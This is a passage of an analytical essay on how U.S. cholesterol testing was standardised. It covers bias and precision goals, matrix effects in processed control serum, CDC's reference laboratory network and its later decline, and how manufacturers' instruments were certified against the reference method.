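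The variation in a patient's own cholesterol gives a separate reason to stop near 3 percent for the CV. Chemists often ask that a test's CV be no more than half of the patient's, because reducing it further makes little difference to the total scatter. Half of the patient's 6.1 percent is 3.05 percent. (The 6.1 figure is from 1993, so the panel can't have used it, although earlier estimates may have been similar.) A laboratory CV of 5 percent increases the scatter that a patient sees by 29 percent over what their own body produces. A CV of 3 percent increases it by 11 percent, and a CV of 1.5 percent by only 3 percent, so a laboratory that spends money on getting from 3 to 1.5 helps its patients very little.

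This argument works for the CV because two random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't apply to bias, which doesn't cancel with anything. There is a good reason for the 3 percent limit on the CV, while the reason for the 3 percent limit on bias is only practical.

### Is the goal tight enough?

*Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines for total cholesterol triglyceride* (Caudill, Cooper and colleagues, *Clinical Chemistry*, 1998) examines whether laboratories that met the goals would classify their patients correctly. The study combined bias, random error, variation in the patient's own levels and the laboratory's quality control, in which a laboratory tests samples of known value alongside the patients' in every run and rejects the run if those samples come out too far off.

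Caudill and colleagues found the goals adequate, with a probability of correct classification above 0.90, as long as each run included at least four control samples, two from each of two pools with different cholesterol levels. This held however large an extra error entered the laboratory's work. This is reasonable because a small extra error rarely moves a patient across the categories they considered, and a large one shows up in the control samples, so the laboratory discards the run before any doctor sees the results.

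The finding depends on how misclassification is defined. Caudill and colleagues counted a patient as misclassified only if the true level was desirable and the result high-risk, or the other way round. For total cholesterol, an error has to move someone across the whole borderline class, from below 200 to 240 or more. The person at 233 who gets a result of 248 isn't counted, and neither is anyone else whose true level is borderline.

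This definition is so lenient that a limit much looser than 3 percent would also pass. The two hardest cases are a person at 199 and a person at 240. If each has a single test with the combined scatter of 6.8 percent, a rough calculation that leaves out quality control suggests that a laboratory could be biased by nearly 9 percent in either direction and still avoid the serious mistake nine times in ten for both. The old interim limit of 5 percent would pass easily. The study is good evidence that a laboratory within the goals seldom makes gross errors, but it is little help in deciding whether the goals should be tighter. Three of its four authors, Cooper, Smith and Myers, were also among the CDC scientists who described the reference network two years later, so they were partly judging their own programme's standard.

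Small errors that make a result too high usually do little harm, which is a reason to ignore them, but errors that make it too low can do more. Under the 1988 guideline, a result of 240 or more led to a lipoprotein analysis rather than straight to treatment, so a borderline patient wrongly placed above the cutoff usually faced one more blood test and some worry. A person at 245 who gets a result of 235 may leave with dietary advice and an appointment in a year, when the same instrument may well produce the same result.

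If the goal were to be tightened, the bias limit would be the better one to change. Suppose a patient with a cholesterol level of 240 mg/dL has two tests. With both limits at 3 percent, the total error is 12.4 percent. Halving the CV limit to 1.5 percent would reduce the total to 11.7 percent, while halving the bias limit instead would reduce it to 10.9 percent. That is about twice the improvement, and the advantage grows with every additional test. A manufacturer can also reduce bias with a single change, by correcting the value on a calibrator, whereas thousands of laboratories would have to work every day to reduce their scatter.

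A tighter limit is harder to check, and a laboratory or its supervisor has to be able to tell whether the laboratory meets it. A group of chemists in central Virginia ran into this problem when they tried to bring their members within the panel's goals. *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations* reports that they needed at least 23 samples to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a bias of 3 percent when the scatter between laboratories was also 3 percent. Halving the bias to be detected quadruples the number of samples, so with the same scatter a limit of 1.5 percent would take about 90. The samples also had to be never-frozen serum from freshly drawn blood, which a laboratory can't order from a catalogue.

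## Why could shared control serum not correct the laboratories?

Fresh serum is hard to send to thousands of laboratories. GAO gives four days as the recommended limit for refrigerating a sample, and one donor can't give enough for every laboratory. Freeze-dried serum keeps for a long time and travels by ordinary post. To make it, a manufacturer pools serum from many donors, freezes it and draws off the water under vacuum, which leaves a powder. The laboratory adds water to get back serum or something very like it.

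The obvious way to correct bias was to make one large batch of control serum, measure it with CDC's reference method and mail it to every laboratory. A laboratory that got 252 mg/dL from a vial with a reference value of 240 would learn that it was 5 percent high and could adjust its instrument accordingly. CAP could already distribute the serum, since its chemistry survey had 12,000 subscribers.

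Shared control serum could not correct the laboratories because it was processed, and many instruments respond differently to processed serum than to fresh serum. Chemists call the resulting error a **matrix effect**, the matrix being everything in the sample except the cholesterol. An instrument with a matrix effect can measure cholesterol accurately in every patient's sample but inaccurately in the control serum, or the reverse.

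### One reading, two errors

Most of the instruments use a chain of enzymes like the one that Allain, Poon and colleagues described in 1974. One enzyme splits the fatty acids from the esterified cholesterol, and two more carry out the colour reaction. All three work in a single water-based reagent, with no earlier step to separate the serum's components.

The enzymes have only a few minutes to reach the cholesterol inside lipoprotein particles, so reagents usually contain surfactants, which break the particles open much as washing-up liquid breaks up grease. Freeze-drying control serum can damage the particles, so that a surfactant chosen for fresh serum releases less of the cholesterol in time, or occasionally more. Preservatives and other additives can slow the enzymes. The redissolved powder can also be cloudier than fresh serum, and the cloudiness blocks light as the dye does. Because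 each manufacturer chooses its own enzymes, surfactant and waiting time, the same vial can produce a different error in each make of instrument. The Abell–Kendall method largely avoids the problem because its hot alkali destroys the particles whatever their condition.

An instrument's reading of a control therefore contains two errors:

$$\text{reading} = \text{true value} \times (1 + b) \times (1 + m)$$

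Here *b* is the calibration bias, which affects patients' fresh serum and controls alike, and *m* is the matrix bias, which affects only the control. Suppose a vial with a true value of 240 reads 228, which is 5 percent low. The instrument may be 5 percent low for every patient. It may be right for every patient, with the whole error due to the vial's matrix. Or it may be 4 percent high for patients, with a matrix bias of about 9 percent in the other direction, in which case adjusting the instrument upwards would make patients' results worse. The laboratory can't separate *b* from *m* using this reading, however carefully it measures the vial.

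The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes consensus guidelines for medical laboratories. CLSI's *Preparation and Validation of Commutable Frozen Human Serum Pools* (1999) also states that even an exact value on the label does little to make an affected instrument accurate.

Manufacturers' calibrators can have matrix effects too, but a manufacturer can adjust the labeled value to suit its own instrument. If a calibrator contains 200 mg/dL and the instrument releases only 95 percent of it, the manufacturer prints 190 on the label and patients' results come out right. A shared control has to carry the same value for every laboratory, so its label can't be adjusted for each instrument.

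### The CAP–CDC study

To separate the two errors, CAP and CDC had 997 laboratories, selected from the subscribers to CAP's survey, measure two samples at the same time. One was a freeze-dried control from the survey, and the other was a pool of freshly frozen serum, which stood in for a patient's sample. *Matrix Effects and the Accuracy of Cholesterol Analysis* (Ross et al., 1993) reports the results, and GAO also discusses them in some detail.

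On the frozen serum, 900 results had a mean bias of 0.1 percent and a CV of 4.6 percent. The small average bias did not mean that each laboratory gave its patients accurate results. Ross and colleagues compared 37 combinations of instrument and reagent and found that 26 had a calibration bias too large to explain by chance. The AM Perspective was 6.3 percent high and the Electronuclear Gemini 5.6 percent low.

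GAO lists each group's bias and number of laboratories, 748 in all. The average bias, weighted by the number of laboratories, is 0.07 percent, so the excellent overall figure came from high and low biases cancelling out. But 229 laboratories (31 percent) used a system with an average bias of more than 3 percent. The list also supports treating instrument, reagent and calibrator as one system. Laboratories using the Olympus Demand were on average 0.1 percent low with Olympus reagent and 5.3 percent high with Technicon reagent.

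GAO quotes Ross and colleagues as finding that "13 methods (41%)" exceeded the 3 percent limit. Thirteen groups in GAO's list do exceed it, but 13 out of 37 is 35 percent. The 41 percent fits 15 out of 37, which includes the two groups with a bias of exactly 3.0 percent. GAO also states that 70 percent of the methods were subject to matrix effects on control material. But 70 percent is 26 out of 37, the share with a significant calibration bias, which is an error on patients' serum. GAO seems to have attached the number to the wrong kind of error, and it gives no count of the groups that had matrix effects.

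The list also shows how much of the disagreement came from the type of system. The biases of the 37 groups, weighted by laboratories, have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percent. If the total scatter was 4.6 percent, what remains is

$$\sqrt{4.6^2 - 2.8^2} = 3.7 \text{ percent}$$

Calibrating every type of system perfectly would have reduced the CV among laboratories only from 4.6 to about 3.7 percent. The remaining variation came from differences between laboratories with the same equipment and from random scatter in each laboratory's results.

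When Ross and colleagues adjusted the results for matrix effects, 92 to 93 percent met the 8.9 percent goal for total error. That is close to the 95 percent expected from a normal distribution with the bias and CV found on the frozen serum. They attributed this partly to the good precision of some biased methods. A limit on total error allows good precision to compensate for bias.

These figures probably make American laboratories look more accurate than they were. The subscribers were mainly hospital laboratories, and the study left out any whose repeated results had a CV above 10 percent or whose bias on any sample was 25 percent or more. GAO points out that these exclusions reduce the scatter. The sample used in place of a patient's had been frozen, so some of what the study counted as calibration bias may have been a matrix effect of freezing.

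### What happens when a laboratory trusts the control

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which ran the country's largest hospital system, provided a cleaner test of the control serum itself. In *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials*, Naito, Kwak and colleagues used 112 VA laboratories that were already within 3 percent of CDC's method on fresh serum. The laboratories received fresh serum and CAP's 1990 survey samples by overnight mail and measured each three times in a single run. Because *b* was known to be small, any large error on the survey samples had to be mostly *m*.

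(Their accuracy on fresh serum was a condition for taking part, so it says nothing about laboratories in general. GAO reports that 63 percent of the laboratories in the VA's standardisation programme had a bias of 3 percent or less.)

Six of the eight main instrument groups had a significant matrix bias, ranging from 8.9 percent low to 4.4 percent high. The last column below shows the calculated result that a patient with a true level of 230 mg/dL would get if a perfectly accurate laboratory in each group adjusted its instrument until the control read correctly.

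| Instrument group | Laboratories | Matrix bias | Patient at 230 after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont Dimension | 7 | −8.9% | 252 |
| Beckman CX4, CX5, CX7 | 12 | −5.5% | 243 |
| Instrumentation Laboratory Monarch | 5 | −3.1% | 237 |
| Baxter Paramax | 7 | −2.4% | 236 |
| Abbott Spectrum | 5 | −0.3% | 231 |
| Hitachi/BMD | 10 | +0.4% | 229 |
| Technicon SMAC, RA | 10 | +1.3% | 227 |
| Kodak Ektachem | 47 | +4.4% | 220 |

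If the control is worth 240 mg/dL, an accurate Dimension reads it as 240 × 0.911, or about 219. The laboratory concludes that its instrument reads low and raises every result by 9.8 percent. The control now reads 240, but the patient at 230 gets 252 and is classified as "high". An Ektachem laboratory, whose instrument reads the control too high, lowers its results and gives the same patient 220. Both laboratories would have reported 230 before the adjustment. Afterwards they agree on the control but differ by 32 mg/dL on the patient.

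CAP later calculated that a total cholesterol test with a constant bias of 9 percent would misclassify 34 percent of results, even with no random scatter.

The control can also conceal an error. In the CAP–CDC study, the large Ektachem models read 4.9 percent low on the frozen serum. If the VA's matrix bias of 4.4 percent in the other direction also applied, such an instrument would read a control within 1 percent of its true value. The laboratory would do very well in the survey while reporting 238 for a patient whose true value was 250, and nothing in the survey result would have warned it. This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies with different laboratories and perhaps different batches of control.

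Under the 1988 law, failing on test samples could have legal consequences. If graders used the reference value as the target, a Dimension analyzer that measured patients' samples accurately would still average 8.9 percent low on the test samples, just inside the legal limit of 10 percent. With an ordinary CV of 2 percent, more than a quarter of its test results would fail.

One response was to calculate a correction factor for each instrument, and GAO describes research on such factors. A laboratory that knows *m* can remove it, but finding *m* requires running fresh serum beside the control on the same instrument, which already gives the laboratory *b*, the number it wanted. Each factor also applies to only one formulation of the reagent and of the control, so a change in either would require a new measurement. With some 160 systems on the market, keeping the factors up to date would have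 required constant remeasurement.

### Where mailed serum did help

A few years earlier, a Dutch programme had reported much better results with mailed serum. Boerma, Jansen and colleagues (1986), in *Minimizing interlaboratory variation in routine assays of serum cholesterol*, tried serum calibrators in a regional pilot with 31 laboratories and then nationally with 138. Each laboratory received three calibrators made from pooled human serum and five human-serum controls, and measured them on four days. The Netherlands Reference Laboratory had assigned the calibrators' values with CDC's version of the Abell–Kendall method. Boerma and colleagues then recalculated the laboratories' results using these calibrators, which cut the standard deviation between laboratories by at least half.

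This is good evidence that a shared calibrator can bring laboratories into agreement. The spread fell by half, more than the American figures would suggest. The result is weaker evidence that the laboratories would agree on patients' samples. The controls were human serum that had also been sent by post. If they had been processed in the same way as the calibrators, an instrument's matrix bias would have affected both and largely cancelled out, so the laboratories would have agreed on the controls whether or not they agreed on fresh samples.

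Boerma and colleagues also reported the gain in accuracy specifically for non-enzymatic methods. This fits the chemistry because the older methods used strong acids, which are less affected by the state of the lipoproteins. By 1994 GAO found that the analysers on the market mainly used enzymes, so the Dutch remedy suited tests that were disappearing.

CDC's Lipid Standardization Program also mailed serum, but in frozen pools, and freezing alters serum less than freeze-drying does. Tiedink and Katan, in *Frozen Storage of Serum Does Not Affect Cholesterol and Triglyceride Concentration*, stored part of the serum from 24 people at −20 °C and found that the cholesterol in the separated lipoproteins had not changed.

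However, serum can keep all its original cholesterol and still give a wrong reading on a routine instrument. The central Virginia chemists tested frozen pools as well as fresh samples, and Tetrault, Miller and Chinchilli (1990) reported matrix biases above 3 percent for cholesterol in 7 of 11 laboratories. The chemists therefore insisted on never-frozen serum.

CLSI's 1999 guideline aimed to produce frozen serum that is **commutable**, meaning that each instrument reads it as it would read a patient's serum with the same amount of cholesterol. It specifies serum from selected donors, taken from naturally clotted blood, and describes how to process, pool and freeze it. CLSI's committee tested two pools by comparing each method's reading of the pool with the value predicted from its readings of the individual donors' samples. If an instrument averages 205 on the donors' separate samples, a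 pool made from equal parts of them should also read 205. A reading of 198 would mean that the processing had introduced an error.

*Reference Materials*, CDC's description of the samples in its Lipid Standardization Program, says that the programme makes its frozen pools according to this guideline. Shared serum can therefore work when tests have shown that it behaves like patient serum on the instruments in question. CLSI considered such "commutable" material preferable to fresh samples in the long run, because it is stable and many laboratories can use the same pool. But the guideline came a decade after the accuracy goals, and commutability has been shown only for the methods tested.

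### Fresh samples and too many laboratories

Organisations that ran surveys responded to matrix effects by no longer checking whether results were correct. Horowitz and Roberts explain in *Proficiency Testing* that surveys came to grade each laboratory against its peer group, the other laboratories using the same method. A matrix bias shared by the whole group then doesn't affect anyone's grade, but neither does a shared calibration bias. A laboratory with a typical AM Perspective would have received a good grade despite its high results, because they matched the average for its group.

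Peer grading detects a laboratory that runs its instrument badly, and it keeps accurate laboratories from failing because of the control, but it can't compare one group with another. Horowitz and Roberts describe a vitamin D survey in which one group averaged about 120 ng/mL on a conventional sample and another averaged about 51. On fresh frozen serum, the first group averaged about 24 and the second about 30, so ranking the two methods by the conventional sample would have put them in the wrong order.

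CAP later added surveys, including one for lipids, that use minimally processed samples with values from a reference method. Horowitz and Roberts write that these surveys are voluntary and more expensive than conventional ones, and that there is too little suitable material for every laboratory in the country. They suggest that a few laboratories from each peer group take part. The others can then learn from their results how accurate the group's method is, and use ordinary controls to confirm that they run it as their peers do.

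In the early 1990s the accepted way to establish a laboratory's accuracy was to split fresh patient samples with a reference laboratory. The laboratory measured part of each sample, and the reference laboratory measured the rest by the Abell–Kendall method, which was slow and manual. The difference showed the laboratory's calibration bias without the use of control serum. GAO thought doing this for every laboratory would be "a difficult if not impossible task". If each of CAP's 12,000 subscribers had sent the 23 samples that the Virginia group recommended, the 13 reference laboratories that GAO counted would have had to measure 276,000 samples, or about 21,000 each.

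Testing each of the 166 types of system once would take about 3,800 samples, fewer than 300 for each reference laboratory. This testing could correct the biases that a manufacturer had built into every instrument of a type, provided that the 13 reference laboratories agreed with one another. It could not remove the differences between laboratories with the same equipment, which the CAP–CDC figures suggest were the larger part of the scatter.

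## How did CDC keep its reference laboratories in agreement?

The 13 reference laboratories could correct manufacturers' instruments only if a tube of serum gave the same result in Seattle, Rotterdam and Osaka as it did at CDC in Atlanta. When CDC took on this problem in 1989, it had more than thirty years' experience with a similar one, from a programme it ran for heart disease researchers.

### The Lipid Standardization Program

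*The Centers for Disease Control-National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute Lipid Standardization* (1989) traces CDC's work on standardising lipid measurements to the 1950s. Researchers studying heart disease in whole populations needed cholesterol results they could compare between places and years. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the part of the National Institutes of Health that funds such research, supported the programme jointly with CDC. By 1989 over 500 laboratories had taken part.

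CDC sends each laboratory frozen serum without telling it the cholesterol value. The laboratory measures the serum by its usual method and reports the results, and CDC compares them with its own. Richter (2019), in *CDC's Lipids Standardization Program*, gives the current routine as three samples a week for 12 weeks, with a new set every quarter. Spreading the 36 measurements over 12 weeks can reveal shifts that a single afternoon of testing would miss, such as those caused by a new bottle of reagent, a recalibrated instrument or a change of analyst.

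Hiding the values also matters because an analyst who knows that the answer is 212 mg/dL will look for a mistake after reading 220 but accept 212 without checking.

The Lipid Research Clinics trial, which finished in 1984, shows why researchers wanted cholesterol measurements to stay consistent over time. GAO reports that it followed 3,806 middle-aged men, whose cholesterol averaged 280 mg/dL at the start, for 7.4 years. Seven percent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, against 8.6 percent of those on a placebo. Doctors also wanted to know how much cholesterol had to fall to produce this benefit, which required consistent measurements throughout the trial. If the laboratories' results had drifted down by 1 percent a year, the men would have appeared to lose about 7 percent of their cholesterol with no change in their blood.

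CDC prepares each pool of serum to last only about two years, so it can't prevent drift by keeping one batch for ever. Its chemists use the reference method to assign a value to each new pool, so the scale has depended on their running that method in the same way for decades. In their account of the network, Myers and colleagues thank Charlene Griffin, the analyst who had been responsible for it at CDC for more than 20 years.

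### Copying the method

The Lipid Standardization Program worked for hundreds of research laboratories, but an estimated 157,000 sites in the United States did clinical laboratory testing. Most used routine instruments that could give misleading results on processed serum, and CDC's one lipid reference laboratory could not measure enough fresh samples to check them all. So in 1989 CDC set up the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network. Myers and colleagues write that the aim was to "clone" the reference method, so that other laboratories would perform it exactly as CDC did.

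The network's priorities changed as CDC learned more about matrix effects. In the 1989 account, its first task was to assign cholesterol values to every commercial lot of calibrator and control material, and its second was to measure fresh serum for manufacturers and clinical laboratories. By 2000, Myers and colleagues no longer considered processed materials a valid way to make patients' results accurate, and comparing fresh samples had become the network's main work. Clinical laboratories could also request a comparison, but few did, with GAO counting 170 applicants in 1991. The network therefore concentrated on manufacturers, whose corrections reach every laboratory that buys their products.

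A member's own bias is unusually important in this arrangement because a manufacturer compares its instrument with one member rather than with the average of all members. If that member reads 1 percent high and the manufacturer adjusts its calibrator to match, every instrument of that type will read 1 percent high, which uses up a third of the 3 percent that the national goal allows. Myers and colleagues cite an analysis by Bennett and colleagues, which found that the reference laboratory's bias is the most important quantity to control in a scheme of this kind. In March 1993 CDC tightened the limit on a member's bias to 1.0 percent, partly because of that analysis and partly because the members had shown that they could meet the new limit.

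### How a laboratory joined and stayed in

CDC began with nine American laboratories that already knew the reference method, either from a study of whether it could be transferred between laboratories or from the Lipid Research Clinics Program. A foreign laboratory also had to show that its government or a national professional society would recognise and support it as a reference laboratory.

A new member set up the method with equipment that met CDC's specifications, and CDC helped through meetings, telephone conferences, audits and on-site training. The laboratory then had to pass Parts I and II of the Lipid Standardization Program, which established that its results were traceable to CDC. After that, it had to meet the network's much tighter limits, which CDC checked in two separate ways.

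The first was a daily check with shared control serum. Until 1992 each member used its own controls. CDC had learned from ten years of the Lipid Research Clinics Program that laboratories agree better when they all use the same controls, so it began to supply every member with two frozen pools, one at 155 to 180 mg/dL and the other at 260 to 280 mg/dL. Members measured both pools alongside their other samples. Each laboratory used its own past runs to set limits on how far a control could stray before it had to reject the run, and CDC capped how wide those limits could be. When ten members measured one pool 50 times each, three of them had set limits for the run average that were wider than the network allowed.

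Analysts know the expected value of a control, so CDC also sent members serum with undisclosed cholesterol values every month. Most of it came from CDC's frozen pools, but from 1991 to 1998 the members took turns preparing every third month's samples from freshly drawn blood. Each set covered three cholesterol levels. Members measured each sample in duplicate, in four separate runs at first and in two runs from 1995. A member passed if its average on each sample was within 1.0 percent of CDC's value and its CV was at most 2.0 percent.

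If one of the three samples fell outside the limits, CDC issued a caution. If two did, or if at least one did in two months out of three, the laboratory had to stop offering reference measurements immediately. CDC then audited the laboratory's method and sent it six samples with known values. The laboratory measured these 48 times in all, enough to detect a difference of 1 percent. A laboratory that still performed badly after three months went on inactive status until it had done acceptable work for another three.

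### An average bias of 0.01 percent

Myers and colleagues report that from December 1995 to February 2000, the network's laboratories met the accuracy limit 97 percent of the time and the precision limit 99 percent of the time. Their average bias relative to CDC was 0.01 percent, and their average coefficient of variation was 0.33 percent.

The 0.01 percent average is the least useful of these numbers because high and low biases can cancel out, as they did in the CAP–CDC study. If five members read 2 percent high and five read 2 percent low, the average would be zero, yet two manufacturers that used different members could end up with instruments 4 percent apart. The average shows that the network as a whole hadn't shifted away from CDC, but not how biased a particular manufacturer's laboratory was.

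The spread matters more for that, and Myers and colleagues also report it for 1,530 results, each from one laboratory on one sample in one month. The standard deviation of the bias was 0.45 percent, and nine in ten results had a bias between -0.7 and +0.7 percent, which is less than 2 mg/dL in either direction at 240 mg/dL. The figures are also consistent with each other, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.45 percent has about 97 percent of its area within 1 percent of zero.

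Some of this spread is chance, and only the part that stays the same from month to month matters for calibration. The shared control serum can be used to estimate that part, because averaging 50 runs removes most of the chance variation. On the pool mentioned above, the lowest laboratory averaged 156.8 mg/dL and the highest 157.7, a difference of about 0.6 percent. The standard deviation among the ten averages was about 0.2 percent, so most of the 0.45 percent was monthly noise. The estimate may slightly understate the differences between laboratories, because they knew the controls' values and the data came only from runs they had accepted. Even so, it made very little difference which member laboratory a manufacturer chose.

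That is stronger evidence for the network than the 0.01 percent, though it has limits. Five American laboratories had dropped out by 2000. Myers and colleagues don't explain why, and their data come from ten laboratories that were still taking part. The comparison also treats CDC's value as correct, so an error that members had copied along with the method, such as its response to other sterols, would not appear as bias at all. (CDC relied on its comparisons with NIST to catch those.)

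Pooled serum also dilutes anything unusual in one person's blood, because it mixes blood from several donors. A laboratory or an instrument can therefore do well on pools and still be wrong about particular people. AACC's *What are the steps of CDC's standardization process?* (2021) says that the bias on individual samples can still be high, and that CDC was adding individual-sample bias to its certification.

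### Nine American members, then one

The network has become smaller and less American since 1994. GAO counted nine American laboratories and four foreign ones that year, and CDC listed the same 13 in March, with laboratories in Milan and Nancy still in training. By 2000 there were five American members and six foreign ones. CDC's *Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network (CRMLN) Member Certification Status* (2023) lists eight members, of which only Medpace, in Cincinnati, is in the United States.

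CDC now tests members twice a year instead of monthly. The limit on bias is still 1.0 percent, and the limit on the CV has fallen from 2.0 to 1.0 percent. CDC's *Procedures for Joining CRMLN* requires a candidate to pass two consecutive rounds, and a certified member loses its certification only if it fails two in a row. The table shows how many rounds each member passed for total cholesterol from January 2020 to July 2023, by the Abell–Kendall method and by isotope dilution mass spectrometry.

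| Member | Abell–Kendall | Mass spectrometry |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC, Rotterdam | 7 of 8 | – |
| National Cerebral and Cardiovascular Center, Osaka | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CEQAL, Vancouver | 8 of 8 | – |
| Fundación Bioquímica Argentina, La Plata | 4 of 8 | – |
| Beijing Hospital | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, Paris | – | 7 of 8 |
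| Medpace, Cincinnati | 4 of 5 | – |

Members passed 45 of 53 rounds (85 percent) with the Abell–Kendall method. The laboratory in La Plata had four of the eight failures. Three of them were in a row, from January 2022 to January 2023, which is enough for a member to lose its certification under CDC's rule. The other members passed 41 of 45 rounds.

This is lower than the 97 percent of the late 1990s, but the older figure counts single samples, while the newer one counts whole rounds and applies a stricter limit on the CV. Given a CV of 0.33 percent, the members of the 1990s would probably have passed the present test more than nine times in ten. Reliability may therefore have declined somewhat, but outside La Plata the evidence is only four failures, too few to be sure. Mass spectrometry has not made the members more reliable so far. They passed 26 of 32 rounds with it, or 81 percent.

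The longer gap between rounds seems to me a more definite loss, because it doesn't depend on small numbers.

If a laboratory's method went wrong just after the laboratory passed in January, it would not fail until July, and it would keep its certificate until it failed again the next January. Under the monthly scheme, CDC could have stopped the laboratory within a month or two.

### Money, and the cuts of 2025

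Both programmes were cheap. Hoerger and colleagues put the combined cost of the Lipid Standardization Program and the network at $1.7 million in fiscal year 2008. That excludes what participants spent, and Myers and colleagues describe the commitment from members' institutions as substantial.

In 2008, to save money, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute withdrew its funding after 50 years. Hoerger and colleagues did a cost-benefit study in response and warned that the programmes might not be able to continue in their present form. CDC kept both programmes going on its own budget. The funding cut does not fully explain the loss of American members, because four of the nine places had already gone by 2000.

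A larger threat came in 2025, when the federal government cut CDC's staff. Emory's Rollins School of Public Health (2025) estimates that the agency lost about a third of its employees that year through layoffs and voluntary departures. Both cholesterol programmes belong to CDC's National Center for Environmental Health, and EHN's *CDC layoffs gut essential health programs, from lead poisoning to HIV prevention* names environmental health among the affected areas. The centre may have regained some staff, since 2LT, an Australian news outlet, reported that a federal judge in Rhode Island had issued a preliminary ruling protecting several CDC divisions, including environmental health. AABB's *CDC Begins Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown* (2025) did not list the centre among the units affected by a further round of notices in October.

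None of these reports mentions the cholesterol laboratory, so its output is better evidence. CDC (2025) listed laboratories that met the Lipid Standardization Program's criteria in the second quarter of 2025, when the layoffs began, and CDC published another list for the third quarter. CDC (2026) certified Medpace's routine Beckman analyser under that programme for the first quarter of 2026. Medpace is also a network member, and CDC's *Certificate of Analytical Quality* confirms that its Abell–Kendall measurements of total cholesterol met the network's criteria from August 2025 to January 2026. Both certificates name Hubert Vesper, the director of CDC's standardisation programmes.

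The work therefore survived the first year of cuts, but its state since the spring of 2026 is harder to judge. CDC updated *CVD Certified Assays and Participants* on 6 October 2026, but the page has no list for the Lipid Standardization Program later than the first quarter of 2026. That may be ordinary delay, since the list for the second quarter of 2025 is dated December 2025. The update is little reassurance that the work continues, because the page gives the same counts of certificates for clinical laboratories, 320 in the last 12 months and 1,604 in five years, as *List of CRMLN Certified Clinical Laboratories* (2024) gave in April 2024.

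Even less information is available about the network. CDC's public record of which members passed stops at July 2023. CDC's *Improving Performance* still reports that the network has eight members and that the long-standing ones evaluate over 300 tests and laboratories a year, but anyone who wants an up-to-date list has to write to CDC.

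## How were manufacturers' instruments certified?

Comparing manufacturers' products with the reference method became the network's main work because it was the most efficient way to improve patients' results. The Laboratory Standardization Panel had agreed that standardisation would work best through the companies that made the instruments and reagents. There were only 45 of these companies, compared with more than 150,000 registered laboratories.

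Certifying manufacturers' systems cost much less than certifying every laboratory would have, judging by the members' fees. CDC's *Total Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) lists a price of $5,000 for comparing one manufacturer's system with the reference method. CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) lists $375 for a shorter comparison, which certifies one laboratory for six months. GAO could not find out how many laboratories measured cholesterol. If only a tenth of the registered ones did, checking them all twice a year would have cost about $11.6 million a year at those prices. Checking all 166 systems on the market would have cost $830,000 every two years, which is how long a manufacturer's certificate lasts.

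A manufacturer can also pass a correction on to all its customers. If the comparison shows that an instrument reads 4 percent high, the company lowers the value on its calibrator's label from 200 to 192 mg/dL, and the hospitals that buy the calibrator only have to enter the new value.

### Fresh serum from forty people

CDC's protocol follows a general guideline for comparing two laboratory methods. The manufacturer collects fresh serum from at least 40 people. Eight of the specimens should have a cholesterol level between 120 and 180 mg/dL, 12 between 181 and 220, 12 between 221 and 260, and eight between 261 and 400. That puts 24 of the 40 near the cutoffs of 200 and 240, where an error is most likely to change a patient's class. If one person's blood yields too little serum, the manufacturer may pool specimens from two people, but no more, because pooling hides individual differences.

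The company separates the serum from the red cells within two hours and may refrigerate it for up to two days. It then measures one part of each specimen fresh on its own instrument and freezes another part, at least 1.5 mL, at −70 °C for the reference laboratory. This makes sense because freezing can affect a routine instrument's results but should have little effect on results from the Abell–Kendall method.

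The instrument measures the specimens in 20 runs, two to a run. The runs must be at least two hours apart, and the operator recalibrates the instrument for each one, so the data cover 20 separate calibrations. Within a run, the instrument measures the two specimens in order and then in reverse (A, B, B, A), so a steady upward drift in its readings raises the averages for A and B by the same amount.

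Every run also includes a control serum of 200 to 240 mg/dL, and the scatter of its 20 readings gives the instrument's CV. A constant matrix effect in this control doesn't matter, because the company needs only the scatter, not the average. CDC still prefers frozen human serum to freeze-dried, because freeze-dried material can add scatter.

The manufacturer has to follow only the instructions it gives its customers. It then sends the frozen portions and its results to a member of the network, which may not begin measuring until it has those results. This prevents the manufacturer from adjusting its readings to match the reference values.

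This protection is incomplete because CDC allows manufacturers to set up the reference method in their own laboratories and check products with it before they apply. A company that measured the same 40 specimens this way would know roughly what results the member would get. The comparison therefore depends partly on the company's honesty, both here and in choosing the specimens.

The member measures each specimen in duplicate, spread over at least three runs. According to CDC's *CRMLN FAQs*, the process usually takes less than eight weeks from sample shipment to certificate.

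### The pass limits

The 2004 protocol has several limits, and a system has to meet all of them.

| What the reference laboratory calculates | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average bias | 3% |
| Average bias, ignoring whether each error is high or low | 3% |
| Bias at 200 and at 240 mg/dL, read from a straight line fitted to the results | 3% at each |
| CV of the control serum | 3% |
| Squared correlation between the two methods (r²) | Above 0.975 |
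| Specimens whose duplicate readings disagree badly | One at most |
| Specimens on which the two methods disagree badly | None, after dropping one if necessary |

A second table in the same protocol raises the allowance for bias from 3 to 3.3 percent. CDC added the 0.3 because members have small biases of their own, about half of which are within 0.3 percent of zero. The larger allowance favors the manufacturer. If the member reads 0.3 percent low, a system that is truly 3 percent high will appear 3.3 percent high, and it should pass. But if the member reads 0.3 percent high, a system that passes at 3.3 percent is really 3.6 percent high.

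Certification sets limits at 200 and 240 mg/dL because an instrument's bias can change with concentration. For example, an instrument with very little scatter might always read 24 mg/dL plus nine tenths of the true value. It would be exactly right at 240, 2 percent high at 200 (reading 204), and 6 percent high at 150 (reading 159). It could still pass, because its average errors stay within 3 percent. The error at 150 does little harm to patients, since 150 and 159 are both desirable levels.

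The limit on the average error ignoring direction catches errors that cancel out in the ordinary average bias. If an instrument read 5 percent high on half of the specimens and 5 percent low on the rest, perhaps because of something in those people's blood, its ordinary average bias would be zero. Its average error ignoring direction would be 5 percent, so it would fail. A system with both the largest allowed bias and the largest allowed CV, 3 percent each, would also fail more often than not, because its average error ignoring direction would be about 3.5 percent.

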